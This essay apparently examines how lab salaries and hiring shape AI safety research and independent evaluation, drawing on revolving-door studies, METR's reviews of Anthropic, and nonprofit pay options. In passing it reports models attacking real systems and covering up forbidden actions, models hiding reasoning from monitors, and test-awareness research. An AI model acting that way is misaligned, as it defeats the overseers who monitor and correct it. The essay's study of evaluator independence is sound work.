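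Silva's count misses a good deal of theory because it leaves out workshop papers and the work that many theorists post online without submitting it to a conference. Silva also took the definition of safety largely from the labs' own safety policies. Another study had labeled 1,882 of the same papers as safety research, but Silva's method classified only 27% of them that way. It classified most of the rest as work on the reliability of ordinary models or as general machine learning. The count also doesn't separate labs from nonprofits.

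Silva attributes the change in topics to the release of chatbots, which gave researchers something new to attack and protect. Some of this change would have happened even if no lab had ever hired a safety researcher. The labs' safety policies may have a separate influence. In Silva's view, they determine which tests researchers build, and those tests affect which work can get funded and published.

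Recruitment could have a similar effect on nonprofits. Lazear's model implies that workers won't pay the full cost of learning an unusual mix of skills, because the mix would lose part of its value if they changed employers. An employer that needs such a mix, such as a nonprofit with an unusual agenda, has to bear more of the cost itself.

For example, junior researchers might think a year of experience that labs value is worth $40,000 to them in later pay. A nonprofit that offers such experience can pay $150,000 and compete on equal terms with one that studies theory and pays $190,000. With $3 million for salaries, the first nonprofit can hire 20 people and the second only 15. A director who is undecided between two agendas and has just lost three people to Anthropic may well choose the one that is easier to staff.

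This would be hard to detect from outside. The director would probably explain the new agenda by its research merits, perhaps sincerely, and the staff she then hired would agree with her.

### Narrowing in AI research as a whole

Larger studies of AI research give some idea of how companies' interests differ from everyone else's. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used a statistical method to identify the topics of AI papers in an online archive of 1.84 million articles. They then measured diversity in three ways, which give different weight to how evenly papers are spread across topics and how far apart the topics are. By two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. By the third, it rose and leveled off earlier.

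In repeated random samples of 1,000 papers involving a company and 1,000 from the rest, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. They concentrated on language, computer vision, advertising and the hardware that large models need. Academic researchers did relatively more work on health and on ethical and legal questions. Companies were also over-represented in work on adversarial attacks, which use altered inputs to fool a model and are now a large part of safety research.

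The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations over three years, adjusting for how much each published. Only 5 of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organizations were clearly distinguishable from zero. The organizations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual organizations were very uncertain.

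Graduates of those four universities have some of the best prospects of a company job, so research there might be narrow because people choose topics with those jobs in mind. It could just as easily be narrow because the universities work closely with companies or can afford the same large experiments. The data also end in 2020, before most of the growth in safety research, and don't cover AI safety nonprofits. Klinger and colleagues give, at most, a reason to expect that research would narrow if it followed companies' interests more closely.

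Researchers who would never want a job at a lab may still follow the labs' lead because they read the labs' papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on generative AI from companies and universities between 2020 and March 2025. Google DeepMind's papers had 69,453 citations, more than those of the top four universities combined. OpenAI and Anthropic had just over 60 papers each, but other researchers cited them heavily. On safety and reliability, each of the three labs had far more citations than leading universities. A nonprofit researcher who builds on the best-known results in her field will therefore often build on a lab's work.

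The labs' papers are becoming a less reliable guide to what the labs want. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also finds signs that AI researchers published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep decline at Google DeepMind. Someone who picks a topic from a lab's papers to impress the lab may be repeating work that it finished two years ago.

### Anthropic's new priorities for interpretability

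A lab's priorities can also change faster than a nonprofit can follow. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into meaningful parts and describing how the parts work together. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research on how models think.

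Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic needs interpretability now, to catch bad behavior during training and use and to predict how training will affect later models. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. The team also spent a lot of time investigating why models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

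Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) described how their team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure progress. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a case at Anthropic in which a simple method worked better than complicated ones. Researchers there wanted to influence whether a Claude model recognized that it was being tested, and they could do so by directly adjusting its internal activity.

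A nonprofit researcher who took up full reverse-engineering in 2023 to improve her chances at Anthropic would have had about two years before the team's interests began to shift away from it. She would still have learned to run experiments on a model's internals, which is also useful for the team's new work. Specializing in a lab's favorite topic is therefore riskier than learning skills that every lab uses. Researchers who understand this should be drawn more toward experimental methods in general than toward any one subject.

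The risk is greater for a nonprofit that chooses its agenda to attract recruits. It might take a three-year grant for reverse-engineering because applicants want experience that the labs value. If the labs lose interest after a year, the nonprofit could be locked into two more years of work on a topic that no longer attracts applicants.

Anthropic's change fits the prediction of Aghion and colleagues that companies concentrate on research that is close to producing a benefit. But the benefit here is mostly safety, and someone at a nonprofit with no prospect of a lab job could agree with all of Lindsey's reasons. Redwood's leaders dropped most of their interpretability work in 2023, when complete understanding was still the main aim of Anthropic's team, so they could hardly have been following the lab's demand.

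### Whether work near the labs is better aimed

The best defense of lab-compatible work is that some behavior appears only in the largest models. If so, researchers who work closely with a lab see problems that others can only guess at, and their topics would probably resemble the lab's because both have seen the same evidence.

Lindsey's concern about unwritten reasoning is a good example. A group studying an older or smaller model might have found that the model's written reasoning revealed almost everything it did, and recommended that companies rely on reading that reasoning. According to OpenAI, the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Without access to the newer models, the group could have spent years improving a safeguard that was getting weaker.

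Labs also learn which safeguards customers get around in practice and which tests their own engineers ignore. From this point of view, a lab's willingness to pay for a project is some evidence that the project is useful. A researcher who moved toward what labs want would then be correcting a mistake, whatever her motive.

This defense works better for some questions than for others. Testing whether a new model hides its reasoning requires access to that model, while proving a theorem about how an agent should reason about its own future versions requires no model. Many other experiments need a model, but freely available ones may be good enough. Fabien Roger concluded after a year at Anthropic that private access to its best models mattered less for his kind of research than people thought.

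How much a lab will pay for research also depends on what it can do with the result. A better monitor lets it release a model with less risk, so it has a clear reason to fund that work. A method that could show that nobody should release such models yet might matter more for safety, but a company that depends on selling access to them has less reason to pay for it. The pull toward what labs want does harm only where they rank projects wrongly, and it is likely to do the most harm on questions such as whether anyone should release these models yet.

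Even if the labs' favorite topics are the best ones, a field can put too many people on them. Klinger and colleagues review economic models in which each researcher has good reason to join the leading approach, though everyone would be better off if a few kept working on alternatives. They give deep learning as an example. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but computers and data were not good enough to use them on a large scale until the 2010s. If everyone had worked on the leading approach of the 1990s, nobody would have been ready to use those ideas when computers and data improved.

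How much this argument matters for AI safety depends mostly on how much time the field has. A theory that needs 20 years and a better computer is reasonable to pursue if the field has 20 years. MIRI's leaders stopped funding agent foundations largely because they thought it had less. If they were right, the field loses little by concentrating on present-day models, even though theory has nearly disappeared from conferences. AI that speeds up mathematics could change this, because a theory might then need two years rather than 20.

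### Telling a pull from a change of mind

A researcher who moves from theory to testing labs' models may have been responding to the evidence, the money or both, and she may not know which. Some signs would still help others judge her reasons.

The order of events is one clue to why a researcher changed topic. At Redwood, the team's explanations scored poorly before the decision to leave interpretability. If a researcher changes topic soon after a public result that counts against her old one, the result probably contributed. Without such a result, if she changed topic shortly before applying to labs, her job prospects are a more likely explanation.

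Another test would compare researchers who read the same papers but have different job prospects, such as one in Berkeley and one who can't get a US visa. If both move toward lab-compatible topics at the same rate, the papers probably persuaded them. If the one in Berkeley moves much faster, the option of a lab job may be the reason, though she also talks to more lab staff and may learn things from them that aren't in the papers.

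The two changes in interpretability allow a similar comparison. Google DeepMind's team published its reasons in December 2025, and outside researchers had a year to consider them before Anthropic announced its own change. Those who moved toward practical work during that year may well have found the arguments convincing. If a much larger group moves in the months after Lindsey's announcement, job prospects at Anthropic become a more plausible cause. But Lindsey's post contains new evidence, so a study would have to check whether that evidence applied to the problems those researchers had been working on.

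Researchers can also make their own cases easier to judge by writing down what they consider good research before they join a lab. Roger said before leaving Redwood for Anthropic that he would judge the move mainly by whether his research there was better or had more impact. A reader asked him what he thought better safety research looked like, worried that without a written answer, his idea of good research might gradually become more compatible with the kind Anthropic does. Some of that change could be good, since he would learn things there, but a written record would make it easier to tell whether he had changed his standard deliberately.

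Roger had already shared a long document about the decision with people he trusted, and the reader acknowledged that it might cover this. Carlsmith instead published a long account of his views and intentions regarding Anthropic shortly before he started working there.

Such a record is useful only if it sets a standard that the researcher could fail to meet. Almost any project can pass as "high-impact research". A standard such as "a method for detecting deception is worth pursuing only if it works on models that its designers didn't train" would be much harder to meet by accident. She could also rank ten possible projects, including some the lab would like and some it wouldn't, and rank them again a year later. If the lab's favorites had moved up, she would have to explain why, and a colleague outside the lab could check whether her explanation rested on evidence.

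She might have a good reason that she could not have foreseen, or one that depends on confidential data, in which case her colleague would have to take her word for it. The record could also be made too late. In the skill-weights example, a researcher starts preparing for a lab job while she still expects to stay at the nonprofit. If she first writes down her standard in the week she accepts an offer, the record won't show any change that came from hoping for an offer.

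## Can researchers judge companies that may hire them?

Since October 2026, six people from METR have been working inside Anthropic with about as much access as an employee, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They assess the risks of the company's models and publish what they find. They have the skills Anthropic hires for, so any of them might apply for a job there. A researcher in that position may worry about her job prospects when deciding what to conclude or how bluntly to say it.

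Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one of the evaluators behind a METR assessment published in November was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The assessment included a checklist from AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that METR staff helped to write, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). One item is whether any evaluator also works for the company or a direct competitor. The answer was "No", which was correct because the item doesn't cover job talks.

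Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. He also names an economist who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist didn't detect that conflict either. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own list of disclosures, though, so METR told its readers more than the standard required.

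### Leniency or rigor

Economists have long studied the "revolving door" through which officials leave to work for the firms they used to oversee. They start from two opposite predictions. One is that officials will be lenient toward firms that might hire them. The other is that officials will be rigorous, which may mean being tough, to show that they are good at their jobs, because firms want people who know the rules thoroughly and can spot a weak argument.

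Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of a lab job that would pay $475,000 a year more than her current one, the gap in the earlier illustration. If a harsh review would cut her chance to 10%, writing it costs her an expected $47,500 a year. If the review would impress the lab and raise her chance to 30%, she gains the same expected amount. Whether the prospect of a job discourages or encourages harsh reviews therefore depends on how the lab reacts to criticism. A head of safety research who needs people to find holes in the company's plans might well want to hire her, while an executive preparing a stock market listing might not.

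### Patents, credit ratings and securities law

The best-known evidence for leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines more than a million decisions on patent applications. Boult, a firm of patent attorneys, puts the number of examiners at over 10,000 and says around 1,000 of them left to join law firms that file patents for clients. The paper compares how the examiners who left had treated their future employers with how they had treated everyone else.

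Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. These figures imply that they granted between 76 and 80 of every 100 applications from future employers, compared with about 68 that they would normally have granted. The result held when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between examiners and between firms, and when they looked only at firms that had hired at least one examiner.

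Some evidence points to favoritism, though there could be an innocent explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) points out that examiners may simply want to work for firms with good patents, in which case they would approve more of those firms' applications on merit. But other inventors cited the affected patents less often, which suggests that the patents were worse than usual. The patents also had broader claims, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions.

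Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms near the one that eventually hired the examiner. People often choose jobs partly by location, so an examiner who joined a Denver firm had probably considered other Denver firms too. Examiners gave these nearby firms, which never hired them, much of the same leniency, so an explicit deal is unlikely to be the main cause. If safety evaluators behave the same way, requiring them to disclose job offers would miss most of the problem, because the leniency starts before any offer exists.

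The evidence on credit-rating analysts is more mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) followed analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, but the study found no sign that they inflated their ratings of other companies.

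In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated securities built from pools of loans. Investment banks often hired these analysts, and the ones they hired had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities, which fits the rigor prediction. However, they weren't more accurate on securities that their future employers had underwritten.

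The best evidence that people can judge potential employers rigorously comes from lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Chicago Booth, people who had left the SEC's enforcement division went on to represent the financial industry four times as often as those from its other divisions, but that alone doesn't show that they did anyone favors while in office. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively. However, the study found some evidence that those who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been softer in enforcement.

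Companies seem to value regulators' expertise. *Exposing the revolving door in executive branch agencies* finds that firms appoint 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators than average after a typical tightening of the rules that apply to them. The firms may need someone who understands the new rules, but they would also hire more former regulators if they wanted to influence how an agency applies those rules.

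These results can fit together. An ambitious official can be rigorous in general, because a good reputation helps her everywhere, and still be lenient in the few cases where her judgement directly affects a firm she would like to join. The rating studies found roughly this pattern. If it also holds in AI safety, the prospect of lab jobs would make evaluators more careful overall but somewhat too lenient towards the lab they hope to work for.

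### How safety evaluators differ

A patent examiner could work for any of thousands of law firms, so annoying one of them does little harm to her job prospects. An evaluator who wants a lab job has only a handful of possible employers, and she may spend months on a report about one of them. These differences and the large pay gap should make leniency more tempting to the evaluator.

An evaluator also has a lot of room for judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. Two honest evaluators could look at the same evidence, and one could call a risk "low" while the other called it "uncertain".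 An evaluator with a reason to prefer "low" could therefore choose it without writing anything she knew to be false.

Other differences give an evaluator more reason to be rigorous than an examiner has. Few people will ever read about the application an examiner decides on, whereas an evaluator usually works in a team and publishes under her name, and other experts read the result closely. In this respect she is more like an SEC lawyer in a public trial. A weak report could embarrass her in front of every possible employer, including a lab's safety staff, many of whom are worried about the same risks.

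METR also can't approve or forbid a model, so a favorable report is worth less to a lab than a granted patent is to a law firm's client. It could still be valuable for reassuring investors, customers and governments, particularly just before a stock market listing. An evaluator's commitment to safety makes her less likely to drop a serious finding to get a job, but it also makes it easier for her to believe that joining a lab and staying on good terms with it would advance safety.

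### Carlsmith's precautions

Few people have written as openly about these pressures as Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. He had written publicly about AI risk for years before joining a company that he thought might cause a catastrophe. His move is only weak evidence of the labs' demand for experimental skill.

Carlsmith expected a lab job to interfere with his public writing, and agreed on rules before he started. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans. If he could no longer do the public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

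This leaves him far more freedom than most corporate employees have. But the subject that requires Anthropic's approval is the one he will have the most inside knowledge about. Carlsmith also acknowledged that informal pressure can restrict people when the rules don't, and that the public may treat employees' opinions differently, which can discourage employees from speaking at all.

He also worried that the company would change what he believed. If nearly all his colleagues shared a view, he might adopt it just because they held it. He had published many of his main opinions about AI before joining and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with each other. He refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn that they were right.

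Carlsmith's financial precaution was to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. He still accepted the shares and recognized that some risk of bias remained.

His last concern was that people would take his move to Anthropic as an endorsement, so he wrote that the kind of AI it builds has at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to try at present. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

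Carlsmith showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it. The company hired him anyway, which suggests that fierce criticism of the industry doesn't rule out a job there. But few applicants have his reputation, and his main criticisms applied to every frontier lab. Anthropic might be less willing to hire someone who accused it in particular of hiding a dangerous test result.

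### The argument over shares

The first reply to Carlsmith's post was about his equity. The commenter thought that anyone who helps judge whether a model is safe should make sure they won't lose a fortune by deciding it isn't. An Anthropic employee who also held shares disagreed. He had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about his shares while doing so. He thought his friends, colleagues and stable, high-status job biased him far more, and that even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had perhaps ten times as much effect as the shares.

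Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not consciously thinking about money is poor evidence of being unaffected by it. The employee accepted that strangers had no reason to take his word for it. A third reader agreed that colleagues might be the greater source of bias, but concluded that safety staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their colleagues' views.

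They also disagreed about how shares affect credibility. Outsiders often assume that a company warns about extinction because it is good for business, so an employee who owns no shares may be more convincing to the public. Inside the company, an employee who owns shares could be more convincing. If she says that a delay will cost her as much as it costs her colleagues, she may persuade those who would ignore a person with nothing to lose.

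Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. He was keeping the shares for now because he cared about what the money could do for others, himself and his family, but he might give them up if his role changed. He noted that a cash salary can bias people too, since an employee may keep quiet to protect it. He was unsure what the general rule should be. Paying safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value, would remove the problem. But if they gave up their shares without compensation, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more powerful.

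Nobody in this exchange had measured either influence, and the employee's best argument is that his shares matter less than his friendships. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the shares harmless. The two probably reinforce each other, because a person with money in a company and friends who believe in it has two reasons to give it the benefit of the doubt.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. This removes one incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company may lose as much by criticizing it as a shareholder would. If an employee owns $5 million in shares and a harsh finding lowers the price by 1%, she loses $50,000 once. The evaluator in the earlier example, whose chance of a job fell from 20% to 10%, loses almost that much in expected pay every year.

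### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published a review that seems to show evaluators can be tough on a possible employer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

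The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk had been low in July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

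This makes it hard to believe that METR's staff write whatever will please Anthropic. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already found that part of the company's reasoning didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

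Still, the October review is a weaker test than it looks, because it fits both predictions. A reviewer who wanted to impress Anthropic's safety team would show her skill by criticizing the argument in detail, and one who wanted to avoid a fight would accept the conclusion. The review did both, but an honest reviewer who believed the risk was low would have written much the same thing. A better test would be a case where the evidence pointed to a high risk, so that an accurate verdict would seriously hurt the company.

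In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that question with a flat no in September, before these latest reviews came out. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also worked from Constellation, a shared research center in Berkeley that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't examine people they have lived with or dated. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

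Friendships could make evaluators lenient even if none of them wanted a lab job. An evaluator might hesitate to write that a former housemate's safeguard doesn't work, or be too quick to believe his explanation. But friends inside a company sometimes tell an evaluator where to look for problems. The field is so small that a rule against such ties might exclude most of the people who understand the models well enough to assess them.

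The terms have improved since Gyges wrote. According to Boero, Anthropic can't veto what the embedded team publishes. It can still redact confidential information, and did so extensively in the first large assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

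Bak-Coleman suggests that evaluators may also be lenient because they fear losing access to the next model. This pressure affects METR as an organization, whatever its staff's career plans. If someone found that METR was too lenient with Anthropic, it would be hard to tell how much of that leniency came from job prospects and how much from access or friendship.

### Coxon's resignation

Some of the sharpest criticism of the labs has come from people who worked there. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff didn't grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they believed no rival would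 be as careful.

Coxon worked on pretraining rather than safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company went against his financial interest. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

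Coxon's case shows that lab staff with a lot to lose can speak out. But he did it while leaving, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He no longer had to worry about what a lab would think of him. A nonprofit researcher who hopes to join Anthropic next year does, so his case is weak evidence that she would speak out too.

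Two Anthropic researchers who kept their jobs are more relevant. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within ten years and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. Nolan also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow automated AI development.

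So employees can say alarming things about AI in public and keep their jobs. But their statements were mostly about the technology and the whole industry, and Anthropic's leaders have issued similar warnings. Signing a letter with 1,300 other people is also much safer than being the only person to criticize a colleague's project.

### What readers never see

Until 2024, some former lab employees had a contractual reason to stay quiet. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI apologized, removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises.

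Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith called this bad, and noted that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. The labs still have confidentiality rules, but those cover information rather than opinions.

Before these changes, some former OpenAI employees had signed away their right to criticize the company, and the agreements were themselves secret. An outsider who saw few former employees criticizing OpenAI might therefore have concluded that most of them were satisfied. The silence of nonprofit researchers who hope for a lab job is just as hard to interpret, even though they have signed no such agreement.

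Visible criticism has the same problem. Two evaluators could each publish five serious criticisms of a lab, even if one found only five problems and the other found 20 but dropped the 15 that would have caused the most trouble. Their reports might look equally tough. The second evaluator could also have reported all 20 but softened each one, changing "this safeguard doesn't work" to "this safeguard would benefit from further testing". A disclosure of redactions wouldn't reveal these omissions or softened claims, because it covers only what the company removed from the draft.

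Tabakovic and Wollmann could measure leniency because they knew how examiners had treated other firms' applications, and could check years later how often inventors cited the patents. Researchers can also compare credit ratings with defaults, but safety evaluations have no such record yet. If a lab's model causes no disaster, the evaluator who called the risk low may have been right or lucky, and nobody can look up the findings she left out.

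Giving the same confidential evidence to two teams that work separately, one of people who might take a lab job and the other of people who have credibly ruled it out, could measure leniency better. If the first team consistently wrote milder reports, leniency would be a plausible explanation, though people who rule out lab jobs may have been more critical of the labs to begin with. The lab would have to give both teams access, and the second team would need members who know frontier models well and are willing to give up the best-paid work in their field.

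## What nonprofits and their funders can do about the pay gap

Evaluators who rule out lab jobs give up the best-paid work in their field, so one way for nonprofits to find more of them is to pay better. METR has nearly matched the top labs on base salary, but the larger gap, in equity, remains.

### Raising pay

Paying 20 researchers an extra $100,000 each would cost a nonprofit $2 million a year, before payroll taxes. Closing the whole illustrative gap of $475,000 per researcher would cost $9.5 million a year. For comparison, the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made just over $140 million of grants in 2025.

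| Raise per researcher | Cost for 20 researchers | Share of $140 million | Cost for 200 researchers | Share of $140 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2 million | 1.4% | $20 million | 14% |
| $475,000 | $9.5 million | 6.8% | $95 million | 68% |

One well-regarded organization could probably raise either amount, but a full match for 200 researchers would take two thirds of the team's grants without funding any new posts.

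A general raise is also an expensive way to keep people, because most of it goes to those who would have stayed anyway. If 4 of the 20 would otherwise leave for labs each year, and an extra $100,000 for everyone persuades 2 of them to stay, the nonprofit spends $1 million for each person it keeps. If the full match, at $9.5 million, keeps all 4, it spends about $2.4 million on each. The same $9.5 million would pay for 27 more researchers at a salary of $350,000.

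The raise makes more sense for people who are hard to replace. In the earlier example of a group of 12, losing two senior researchers cut output roughly in half. Closing the full pay gap for that group's three senior researchers would cost about $1.4 million a year, though the junior researchers might resent it.

Partly matching lab pay could be enough to weaken researchers' incentive to specialize in the skills labs want. In the skill-weights example, a researcher with a 30% chance of moving to a lab did better to specialize in those skills once lab pay passed 1.75 times her own. Including shares, the ratio was about 2.4. Another $120,000 from the nonprofit would lower it to 1.75, at a quarter of the cost of a full match.

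METR's main problem may be finding suitable people rather than money, however. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in August that the organization, which then had 35 staff, could raise the funds it needed but couldn't hire enough of the right people. In a fundraising appeal, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she wrote that money did limit recruitment to some degree, given how fast pay at AI companies was rising.

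If suitable people are scarce, higher pay at one nonprofit helps the field only when it attracts people from outside the nonprofits. METR has attracted at least one such person. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move to METR in September and argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. As far as anyone can tell, METR's salaries didn't cause the move, but they presumably made it easier to afford.

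METR is also recruiting from another profession. It offers $402,048 to $578,583, more than it offers for research jobs, for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* who has investigated serious security breaches from start to finish. Candidates could come from banks or security firms, so hiring one needn't weaken another safety group.

### Objections to high nonprofit pay

People who accept low pay show that they care about the work. Critics of high salaries worry that better pay will attract people who don't care about it, and that these people will later hire others like themselves. Researchers often choose their own questions, so someone with little interest in the mission might pick whatever is most fun to study.

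Others reply that willingness to earn less is a poor guide to judgement. In research on the general public, willingness to give to distant strangers had a correlation of only about 0.24 with interest in giving effectively. A critic considered 0.24 fairly large for personality research and doubted that the questionnaires measured either trait well. Low pay also screens out some committed people, such as those with children to support in Berkeley.

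Matching company pay in full, including shares, would remove this selection. METR's policy keeps some of it, since researchers may still have to give up several hundred thousand dollars a year in shares.

Donors may object too. American charities have to publish the salaries of their best-paid staff, and directors fear that high salaries will put people off. One donor admitted being nervous about charities that paid fully competitive wages, but gave this only about 2% of the weight in deciding where to donate. The donor's better reason for liking a pay gap was that staff who could clearly earn more elsewhere have less need to exaggerate what their charity achieves.

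Smaller groups have more to lose. A group that pays five researchers $150,000 each spends $750,000 a year on salaries. It would need almost $2 million a year to match the $395,000 midpoint of METR's later range. If it can't raise that, METR becomes another employer that can outbid it.

Barnes has said she tries not to pull people away from other good work, and that only two or three of METR's employees had previously held full-time technical safety jobs. A critic listed 14 who had some involvement in AI safety before joining. Barnes answered that several of them had come straight from their studies or from nontechnical work. These work histories don't show how much METR's hiring hurts other groups, because a small nonprofit might have hired one of those students a year later.

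Raises that keep researchers from leaving for labs can also lock them into failing projects. A researcher who earns $500,000 at one nonprofit and loses faith in its agenda may find that the others offer $200,000. She then has to give up $300,000 a year, join a lab or keep her doubts to herself.

Staff at wealthy funders can also find it hard to leave, since funders often pay more than the groups they support. Coefficient Giving began offering modest severance to people who leave voluntarily, partly to make this easier, and several employees have since left for lower-paid nonprofit jobs. A research nonprofit could do the same. If 2 of 20 researchers on $395,000 left each year with six months' pay, the severance would cost $395,000 a year, about a fifth as much as a $100,000 raise for all 20. The nonprofit would probably want to exclude people who were leaving for a lab, to avoid subsidizing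 those moves.

### Becoming a company

A safety group can become a company in order to grant shares, which a charity can't do. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter alongside profit. Luthien, which is building products for AI coding agents, made the same change this year and cited Apollo's approach. Goodfire, which does interpretability research, has been a company from the start.

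Neither Apollo nor Luthien gave staff pay as a reason for becoming a for-profit company. Apollo pointed to fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet. In December 2024, when it was still a nonprofit, Apollo Research (2024) reported that its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising and still lacked long-term funding commitments of at least $1 million a year. Hiring was going well, and its first-choice candidates had accepted every offer in the previous six months. Luthien wanted to move faster than grant cycles allow, and had joined a start-up program that admits only for-profit companies.

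Shares in a small company are also a poor substitute for shares in Anthropic. To match the grant assumed earlier, worth $1.6 million over four years, a company valued at $50 million would have to give each researcher 3.2% of its shares. Twenty researchers would own 64%, leaving only 36% for founders and investors. At a valuation of $5 billion, all 20 grants would take only 0.64%.

Goodfire may be large enough for this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Few safety groups could hope for such a price. Staff may also have no way to sell their shares until a company is bought or listed on a stock market.

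Investors usually expect a return, so the company needs something to sell. Apollo raised its first investment to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents, and is prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Its researchers may therefore have a reason to please the labs even if none of them wants a job there. A product with paying customers can also commit an organization to an agenda as firmly as a three-year grant does.

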